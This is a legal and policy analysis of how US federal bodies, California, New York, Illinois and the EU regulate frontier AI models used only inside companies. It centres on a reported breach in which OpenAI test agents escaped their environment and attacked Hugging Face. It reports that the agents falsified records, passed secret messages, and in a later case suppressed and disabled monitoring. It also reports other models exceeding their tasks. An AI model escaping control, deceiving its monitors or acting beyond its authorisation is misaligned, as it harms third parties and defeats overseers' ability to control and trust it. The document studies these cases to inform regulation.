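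Enforcing this demand would be a major change, because the visa incident happened in testing and did little damage. But Aydogan notes that the Force's statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. A White House statement cannot by itself make a company liable for a fine; the administration would need to rely on an existing statute, as Biden did, or persuade Congress to pass a new one. The day after the Force's first meeting, CISA and two other federal agencies published practices for handling incidents during AI training, which are also voluntary. For now, companies have no legal duty to comply with the demand, though ignoring it would risk the administration's anger, which may be a strong deterrent for a firm that has already faced export restrictions.

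### Investigations by the FTC and Congress

Federal investigators can obtain information that no law requires a company to volunteer. A day after AI companies signed the accord, news broke that the FTC was investigating them (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). By mid-October the agency had sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Each is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also intends to make senior executives testify under oath, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (The News International).

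The subpoenas cover models behaving aggressively or without authorisation during testing, so the FTC may learn a lot about models that were never on sale. If a company refuses to comply, the agency can ask a court to compel it. But the FTC generally keeps what it collects confidential during an investigation. The public may see some of it if the agency brings a case or publishes a settlement, but otherwise may see none.

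Congress has more freedom to publish what it finds. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Congressional committees can subpoena documents and question witnesses in public hearings. The Justice Department could also investigate if it suspected a crime. In November, it announced a task force to coordinate its AI cases (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*).

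However, investigators need a reason to start, and in 2026 it was usually an incident that was already public. Arnold and Llerena want investigative powers for authorities as well as better reporting rules, because officials often can't know which details they need until after a serious event. They also point out that when reporting is voluntary, companies that come forward attract more scrutiny than those that don't. The FTC's subpoenas fit that pattern, since they went to two companies that had disclosed several of their own failures.

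The administration may be trying to reduce this disincentive. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website, reports that the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. This is weak evidence for an important change, and agencies would not have to comply. If they did, companies would risk less by reporting an incident, but they would still have no general federal duty to disclose an unreleased model that had not yet caused one.

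## What must developers tell US states about internal use?

Three states have passed laws that require AI developers to tell officials about the risks of using frontier models internally. California's has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027 and follow California's closely, often word for word.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), requires the largest developers to publish a general safety plan, publish a report on each new model they deploy, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. Only the report on each model has to tell the public about a particular model, and developers don't have to publish one for a model that stays inside the company.

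### Which companies and risks SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, whether or not they ever release it. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), so a developer can't stay below the threshold by dividing the work into stages.

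Most of the duties that concern internal use apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. This test works badly for companies that only use their models internally, because they may have plenty of investors' money but little revenue. For example, if Safe Superintelligence trained a frontier model while developing its one planned product, it would have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But with revenue below the threshold, it would not have to give the state a summary of its internal use. The California Legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It told the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

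The duties concern "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind. The model must:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
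- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from deploying it, so a danger that arises entirely inside the company counts. But its high threshold for harm excludes many risks. If agents broke into another company and did a few million dollars' worth of damage, the harm would fall far below the threshold, though a careful developer might treat the break-in as evidence that something worse could happen.

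### Why an internal model needs no public report

A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, state how far outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else it did to follow its safety plan. A system card can serve as the report if it contains all of this information.

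The California Legislature defined "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Employees are not third parties in the ordinary sense. A company can therefore use a model internally for any work, indefinitely, without deploying it, and no deadline requires a report after six months or a year. The same applies to internal versions of released models. For example, a company that removes the safeguards from a model already on sale and gives that version only to its staff has not deployed the new version.

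Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate a model is also not deployment, so METR or a hired red team can test a model without the developer having to publish a report. This exception is sensible because a developer that had to publish before outside testing would have a reason to avoid it. But it also means people outside the company may work with a model for weeks before the public learns it exists.

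SB 53 does not define "third party", so some cases are unclear. A contractor who tests the model falls within the exception. A contractor who uses it to do the company's accounts is not developing or evaluating it, so the company would have deployed the model if the contractor counts as a third party. The Legislature also did not specify whether one affiliate is a third party to another, although it added affiliates' revenue together for the $500 million test. Alphabet, for instance, might argue that use by any of its subsidiaries is internal.

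SB 53's definition of deployment settles most of the doubt about whether Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview. Giving selected organisations access on 7 April 2026 appears to meet the definition, and Anthropic published the system card that same day. The earlier pilot with a few partners is harder to classify. The report was due when the pilot began if the partners were mainly using the model to find flaws in their own software, but it was not yet due if the pilot's main purpose was to evaluate the model.

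### What the published framework must cover

A large developer must also publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework covers all of the company's frontier models, so it doesn't depend on any release. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

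Three of the ten topics that a framework must cover refer directly to internal use or unreleased models:

- how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally";
- how it secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, by insiders or outsiders;
- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

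SB 53 requires the company to publish its framework and comply with it. The duty to comply may be the law's strongest constraint on internal use. If a company promises to run certain tests before giving a new model to all its staff and then skips them, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty even if no customer ever uses the model.

California requires developers to describe how they approach each topic but sets no minimum standard for the approach, so each company decides what to promise. A company that commits to specific tests and deadlines takes on more legal risk than one that writes in generalities. Federal deception law creates the same perverse incentive to be vague.

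The Legislature also left "extensively" undefined. It could refer to the number of staff using a model, the amount of computing power they use, or the range of tasks they give it. For example, only a few OpenAI staff had used its internal-only prototype for research, yet most of the agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach ran on it. That would count as light use by number of employees but very heavy use by number of agents. Until a court or the Legislature defines the term, each company can choose a reading and write it into its framework.

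But the word applies only to the review that comes before a decision to use a model. The topic of managing risk from internal use has no such qualifier, so a framework has to deal with that risk even when few people use the model.

A company may redact the public version of its framework where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Details of how a company guards its weights or monitors its internal agents are obvious candidates for redaction.

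### The internal-use summary

SB 53 requires only one regular report about internal use. Every three months, a large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), California's disaster-response agency, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The developer may instead follow "another reasonable schedule" if it sets one and tells Cal OES in writing. The duty doesn't depend on deployment, so it covers models that the developer never intends to release.

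SB 53 requires a developer to summarise only the assessments it has made, and does not directly require it to assess each model its staff use. The framework partly fills this gap, since the developer must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use and then do what it has described. But the developer writes the framework, and what the state learns depends largely on it. If the framework calls for an assessment only when a model reaches a certain level of capability, the developer would have nothing to summarise for a model it judges to be below that level.

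SB 53 also sets no minimum contents for the summary, as Transformer pointed out. The developer need not name the model, say when staff began using it, list its permissions or estimate how much research it does. A few sentences covering all the developer's internal models might be enough. Because the summary concerns only catastrophic risk, the developer could also leave out smaller failures, including ones that other companies would want to know about.

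The timing is also loose. Cal OES doesn't have to approve a developer's schedule, which only has to be reasonable, a term a court would have to interpret. Even three months is longer than some periods of internal use. Mythos Preview was used internally for 42 days before Anthropic announced it. A company that filed at the end of each calendar quarter would have sent a summary on 31 March, a week before the announcement, but one that had filed in mid-February would not have owed another until mid-May.

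Cal OES must restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request government documents. The California Legislature said that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a fair concern, because a summary might describe a weakness in a company's monitoring that the company has not yet fixed. But the exemption covers the whole summary, including any parts that wouldn't help anyone attack the company. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the amendments.

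The summaries may not reach many officials either. SB 53 expressly allows Cal OES and the attorney general to share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the Legislature, the governor, federal officials and other state agencies, but the provision does not mention internal-use summaries. It is debatable whether this omission forbids sharing them, but a cautious official could easily conclude that it does. SB 53 also requires Cal OES to review incident reports from developers, but it does not require Cal OES to review the summaries or expressly empower it to ask follow-up questions about them.

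### False statements, whistleblowers and penalties

A frontier developer of any size may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. Neither rule applies to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

These rules cover unreleased models, and California, unlike the FTC, does not have to show that a statement mattered to consumers. If a company told Cal OES that its controls would prevent a model from escaping and causing a catastrophe, when its own tests had shown otherwise, it could be liable even if the model had no customers. The ban on false statements is much less useful against a company that says nothing.

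When a company does stay silent, its employees may be the only people able to warn the state. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, the four kinds of serious event that developers must report. The company may not punish them, or bind them by contract to silence, for telling:

- the attorney general or a federal authority;
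- a manager;
- another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem.

To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports each quarter with directors and officers, except those accused of wrongdoing. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

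An ordinary engineer who sees an internal model evading its monitors would probably not be a covered employee. According to METR's comparison of the state laws, updated in July 2026, other California law gives some protection to all employees based in the state if they report a suspected breach of SB 53, or of another state or federal statute, to a government agency or to the right person at work. But so few rules cover internal use that an engineer could see something dangerous that breaks no law, and would then have weaker protection for reporting it. Contractors have even less protection, because legislators removed them from SB 53's whistleblower provisions before passing it, as the California State Assembly analysis records.

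The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A large developer risks this penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own framework. The provision names only large developers, so a smaller developer that hid a critical safety incident would violate SB 53 without facing this penalty.

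A $1 million fine is less than 0.001% of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in September. A company could commit several violations at once, and a lawsuit might worry investors and customers more than the fine would. Even so, fines alone are unlikely to deter the companies that SB 53 mainly targets.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. This exception could matter for models built for defence work, which may be among the least likely to be released publicly.

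### A model's filing dates under SB 53

A hypothetical large developer in California has already published its framework and sends its internal-use summaries at the end of each calendar quarter. In 2027, it takes a new frontier model through the following stages.

| Date | Event | What the developer owes under SB 53 | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Training ends | No new filing, but the company must already protect the weights as its framework describes | Nobody |
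| 1 February | Staff begin using the model | No notice, but the company must carry out any review that its framework requires before extensive use | Nobody |
| 1 March | Outside evaluators begin testing | Nothing, because access for evaluation is not deployment | Nobody |
| 31 March | The quarter ends | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Cal OES, in confidence |
| 20 April | Twelve customers get a preview | A transparency report, on or before this date | The public |
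| 30 June | The quarter ends | A summary of any further assessment of internal use | Cal OES, in confidence |
| 15 July | Anyone can buy access | A new transparency report only if the company has substantially modified the model since the preview | The public |

The state first learns of the model 58 days after staff start using it, if the company has finished an assessment by then and chooses to identify the model. The public learns of it after 78 days. The small preview triggers the public report, and the general release in July may add nothing to that report.

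Small changes to the example would greatly affect disclosure. If staff had started using the model on 1 April, Cal OES might have received nothing about it until the end of June, more than two months after customers got the preview. The result would be the same with the original dates if the company filed only in June and December, although it would have to defend that schedule as reasonable. If the company cancelled both the preview and the release, the public would never receive a transparency report, however long staff used the model, but Cal OES would still receive summaries of any new assessments.

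The developer would separately have to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### How New York and Illinois differ

The same developer would owe similar filings to New York and Illinois in 2027. New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules under it. If those rules can cover internal-use summaries, the office could decide what the summaries must contain. Cal OES could not do the same in California, because SB 53 lets it make rules only about which federal incident-reporting standards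 can replace the state's own.

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a large developer must likewise send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* uses the same words as California's law to require that the framework cover the security of unreleased weights and the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' overall frameworks as identical, while researchers at METR think New York requires more detail. More detail could make the sections on internal use more informative, but it would not change what they have to cover.

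New York also exempts internal-use assessments from its public-records law, according to *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, by the insurance and risk publisher IRMI. When the New York office passes on reports it is allowed to share, it may decide whether to consider risks to trade secrets and security, while California officials must "strongly consider" them.

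Most of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies from 2027, including the internal-use summary, but the framework and a new audit requirement start on 1 January 2028. For a year, Illinois will require summaries of risk assessments without requiring a framework that explains when a company must do those assessments. This should matter little in practice, because large developers will already have frameworks under California's law.

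Developers send the summaries to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. A developer may propose its own schedule, as under California's SB 53, but Illinois added the phrase "as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency". The wording leaves unclear whether the agency must agree to the schedule itself or only to later updates. If it must agree to the schedule, Illinois has fixed one of the weak points in SB 53.

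Illinois protects the summaries as strictly as California does. Only agency staff and members of the attorney general's office with a specific need to know may see them. They are exempt from the state's Freedom of Information Act, and the provision on sharing reports with other parts of government mentions only critical safety incidents. Illinois also widened the exception in its definition of "deploy" to cover access mainly for researching a model, as well as for developing or evaluating it. A developer could therefore open a model to a large group of academic researchers without having to issue a transparency report.

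The audit could make a bigger difference. From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year and provide access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. METR describes the audit as a check on procedure, meaning that the auditor examines whether the company followed the required processes, not whether its models are safe. But the audit covers compliance with the whole section of the law that requires the internal-use summary, so an auditor should notice if a company has never sent one or has ignored its own rules on internal use. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The three laws provide for no other regular outside check on what companies tell the state about internal use.

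Both states also require large developers to file a disclosure statement. From 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in Illinois without a current statement. The New York State Senate text likewise penalises anyone who develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model in the state without one. A company with a purely internal model would therefore have to file. But the Illinois statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and nothing about the model.

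New York and Illinois require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Illinois law may also protect more whistleblowers. METR notes that SB 315 amended the state's general whistleblower law without naming who may receive a disclosure, so the protection might extend to an employee who goes to the press.

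### Evidence on compliance

California has set up the reporting channel that SB 53 requires, a secure online portal where developers can file incident reports and internal-use summaries and the public can report incidents. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes the portal but does not list which companies have filed, how many summaries Cal OES has received, or which developers have set their own schedules. On the default schedule, a developer that the law covered from the start should have sent three summaries by the end of September 2026.

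Legislators seem to know little more than the public does. At a hearing on the Hugging Face breach on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", as Mission Local reported. Her remark doesn't show that any company has broken the law, and she also observed that none of the companies had reached the threshold for an incident report when the law passed. But if the chair of the responsible committee can't tell whether companies comply, the confidentiality rules are probably keeping even basic information from the legislators who would have to amend the law.

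Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the breach, according to Mission Local, and he may learn more from it. Because a company must follow its own framework, he could examine whether OpenAI kept its commitments about internal models, even if the breach itself was not reportable.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, is the most substantial outside study so far. It describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what the companies claim. Its summary presents several basic matters as choices that California makes at the start of implementation, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. The law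 had already been in effect for more than ten months, which suggests that public checking of companies' claims is much less developed than the state's reliance on those companies.

Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which would happen through internal use. They know the subject well but aren't entirely detached from it, because one has since moved to Cal OES and another to Anthropic.

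Three annual reports are first due by 1 January 2027. Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor anonymized, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports, and the Department of Technology must deliver its recommendations on the definitions. The incident report may contain little, since Cal OES decided that even the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold. None of the three reports has to cover internal-use summaries, so they may not reveal whether any developer has sent one.

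## Did the Hugging Face breach have to be reported?

US state law probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Three states have incident-reporting rules for frontier AI, but only California's were in force in July 2026. Under California's law, SB 53, most incidents are reportable only if they cause physical injury or enormous damage. However, SB 53 does not exempt unreleased models, and its exception for safety tests is narrower than some news reports suggested. OpenAI's best argument against having to report is that the breach did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but that claim is debatable.

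### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature defined a critical safety incident as any of four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

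New York and Illinois define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena, so a similar breach in 2027 would raise the same questions there.

Reports are due within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. California's 24-hour limit for an imminent risk of death or serious injury applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. A dangerous near miss that fits none of the four kinds has no deadline.

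The 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, not from when it should have discovered it, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time to report. OpenAI linked the intrusion at Hugging Face to its own agents on 20 July. If the breach was reportable, the report was due by 4 August. Under a 72-hour rule, it would have been due by 23 July.

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before either date. A mandatory report might not have added much, because Cal OES's form only has to ask for:

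- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short, plain description;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The last question shows that the Legislature expected some reports to concern internal use. The definition also does not require the developer to have deployed the model. OpenAI therefore could not have refused to report merely because most of the agents ran on an internal-only prototype. The prototype would have to exceed the computing threshold for a frontier model, which seems likely because OpenAI described it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

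Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could probably have filed one itself. But Cal OES is only required to review reports from developers.

### The three kinds that require harm

The agents injured nobody, and nothing suggests that they stole a frontier model's weights.

Even a theft of weights would not have been reportable unless it led to an injury. SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a nearly identical definition that also covers thefts leading to property damage or loss, so a court would probably conclude that the Legislature deliberately left property out of the reporting duty. OpenAI might therefore not have to tell California if a foreign government copied its most valuable model and no one was injured.

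The breach came closer to a catastrophic risk, because the agents did two things that SB 53 lists: they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. But the harm was nowhere near the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. It would be a strained reading to count any harm from a risk of this kind, even though the Legislature wrote only "harm", because a risk of mass death has not materialised until many people have died. A fall in the victim's valuation would not count towards the $1 billion either, because the Legislature excluded losses in the value of a company's shares from property damage.

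It is easier to show that OpenAI lost control of its models. SB 53 does not define loss of control, but the term easily covers agents that leave their test environment and attack another company for days. However, a loss of control is reportable only if it injures someone, and nobody was injured, so the breach does not qualify on this ground either.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

That leaves deception of the developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen information. But they warned that deception is hard to define, especially if it depends on what an AI agent intends. On another view, the agents simply used every available means to complete the task. At the time, outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

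There is now better evidence that they had, because the outside investigators later found falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. Mission Local noted that the agents had also left one another secret messages.

SB 53 also requires that the model use deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Much of what the agents did fits this poorly. According to KQED, they escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the internal service that fetched software packages for them. Exploiting that flaw defeated a control but didn't necessarily deceive anyone. The agents also used stolen credentials, which is more like deception, but they used them against Hugging Face rather than their developer.

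The falsified records are stronger evidence, because a developer relies on such records to monitor its agents. OpenAI could reply that the investigators found only small trials, which may not have misled anyone. But the law describes a model that uses deceptive techniques "to subvert" controls or monitoring, and that phrase can cover an attempt as well as a success. The agents' conduct probably qualifies as deception, although a court could disagree.

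Lying to outsiders does not count as deception of the developer. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists an incident in which an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. If the model deceived only the police, Anthropic would not have to report the incident on that ground.

### Does the exception for evaluations apply?

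KQED reported in July that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local likewise described the reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation. If they are right, the agents' deception did not trigger the reporting requirement, because it happened during a test.

But the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the behaviour is deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to find out how well its models could hack, so Arnold and Llerena think the exception arguably does not apply. To their knowledge, OpenAI had not contemplated an attack on a real company, let alone designed the test to produce one.

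OpenAI could argue for a broader reading. It had told the models to hack and switched off the filters that would normally stop them, so breaking through barriers was, in a sense, what it was testing. But under that reading, a developer could avoid reporting almost any deception by a model during a hacking test. The Legislature directed courts to interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, and it described timely incident reports as essential for informing authorities about emerging risks. Both points favour Arnold and Llerena's reading.

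The exception still serves a sensible purpose under the narrower reading. If a developer tests whether a model will deceive its monitors, and the model does, the developer has learned what it wanted to know. Requiring a report each time could discourage companies from running such tests. It is less clear whether the exception would cover a model that goes well beyond what the researcher asked for. In one test that KQED describes, a researcher asked an early Mythos model from Anthropic to escape from a sealed-off system and then make contact. The model succeeded, then also found a way onto the wider internet.

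The exception also applies only to deception. If a model under test escaped and injured someone, the developer would have to report the incident whatever the test was for.

### Did the breach show a greater risk of catastrophe?

Arnold and Llerena think this would be the hardest part of the definition to satisfy. The agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own does increase the possible consequences of their actions, but so do most improvements in AI models. The financial harm was limited, nobody was injured, and the breach was far from causing mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

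The wording also helps OpenAI. A model must use deception "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which suggests that the deception itself must demonstrate the risk. On that reading, a serious attack accompanied by minor deception might not qualify. The agents' small attempts to falsify records are weaker evidence of catastrophic risk than the attack is.

The state also has a reasonable case. Agents that hide their actions are harder to stop, and about 700 of them joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It also described the attack as evidence that highly capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions nobody directed. If the test is whether the incident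 revealed more danger than the developer had recognised, that statement is useful evidence for the state.

But SB 53 does not specify the baseline for the increase in risk. It could be earlier models, the same model under working safeguards, or what the developer believed before the incident. The law also does not define how large an increase is material. OpenAI still has the better argument, because the increase must be in the risk of a catastrophe, and hacking a company to pass a test is fairly indirect evidence of that risk. Stronger signs that the agents had planned or concealed something more destructive could change the answer.

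A developer has to make this judgement before the state has seen the evidence. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to provide the information needed to judge whether an incident was dangerous. The outside investigators published their findings on 26 August, 22 days after a report would have been due.

### What Cal OES decided

Cal OES reached the same overall conclusion. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, told the state legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson later told the news site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

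Neither statement explains which part of the definition the breach failed to meet. If Cal OES relied on the lack of a demonstrated increase in catastrophic risk, the text supports its conclusion. If it relied on the exception for evaluations, it probably read that exception too broadly. The reason matters for later incidents because companies run many of their most capable models in tests with some safeguards removed. If every evaluation were exempt, companies would not have to report much of their models' deception during internal use, however dangerous it was.

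Snow also spoke 16 days before the outside investigators published their evidence of falsified records. The spokesperson's later comment does not indicate that Cal OES changed its position. A court would not have to accept Cal OES's interpretation, but it would consider the question only if the attorney general sued OpenAI for failing to report.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, also reports that the breach fell outside the existing disclosure rules. OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation.

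### Two other incidents under the same definition

An unreleased OpenAI model posted its results openly on GitHub because the benchmark's instructions called for it. The model disobeyed OpenAI, but it injured nobody and did not obviously deceive the company, so the incident was probably not reportable.

A discovery that OpenAI reported in early October is a closer case. Agents deployed inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The law would require OpenAI to report this if the agents used deception during ordinary work, where the exception for evaluations would not apply, and if the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

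Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the takeover of the German wiki either.

### The attorney general's investigation and lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta has taken a different legal route. He announced a formal investigation into the breach in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company. Bonta said developers had a legal responsibility to ensure that their models did not carry out cyberattacks, including during testing and development.

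On 16 November, the California Attorney General sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance is a harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

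These claims let Bonta challenge how OpenAI tested its models without first proving that the breach was a critical safety incident. SB 53 allows this because the Legislature specified that its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its controls were inadequate. Some of the same facts could support a claim under SB 53, which bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. But an internal policy may not be part of a company's published framework, and a statement about ordinary cybersecurity may not concern catastrophic risk.

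Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of the escape in the weeks before the attack. The difference between ignoring and missing a sign could matter in a future reporting case, because the 15 days to report begin when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that misses a sign has not discovered an incident, but if it understands the sign and ignores it, its report may be late.

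In the complaint, Bonta states that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Incident reporting had not made this public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Under SB 53, OpenAI would have to report such a case only if the loss of control caused death or bodily injury, or if the case qualified as deception or as the result of a catastrophic risk.

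Bonta says he still lacks a full account. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to address it and would continue to engage with Bonta's office.

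The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant per violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. The total would depend on how many violations the court counted. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could affect the company much more than the penalties. No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported on the case in November.

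Private groups are trying a similar approach. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other organisations brought their own complaint that month against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies. The groups rely on the Unfair Competition Law and are seeking a court order, not damages.

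## Does EU law reach models used only inside a company?

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) does not mention internal deployment, and it is unclear whether the Act covers a general-purpose model that a company uses only for its own work. The European Commission, which enforces the rules for these models, thinks the Act covers some internal use. If a company plans to release a model in the EU, it has duties that start long before the release, including one that starts before training. The law is least clear about models that a company never plans to release, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

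The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 and bind American companies that supply the EU market. The strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws.

### Placing on the market and putting into service

The Act has two triggers. The first is placing a model or system on the market, which means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the company charges. Selling access online is the usual example. The second is putting a system into service, which means supplying it for first use, either to a customer or for the company's "own use in the Union". Internal deployment fits the second definition well.

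But under Article 2(1)(a), which sets the Act's scope, only AI systems can be put into service. General-purpose models come within scope when a provider places them on the market. A model is the trained network, while a system also includes the interface, tools and permissions that let people use it. The duties to assess systemic risk and report serious incidents apply to models, so on a literal reading, a company could use a model internally for years without triggering them. Article 3(63) supports that reading, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

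The main support for a wider reading is recital 97, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain what lawmakers meant. EU courts use recitals to interpret the law, but a recital cannot override an article. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, three sentences matter here:

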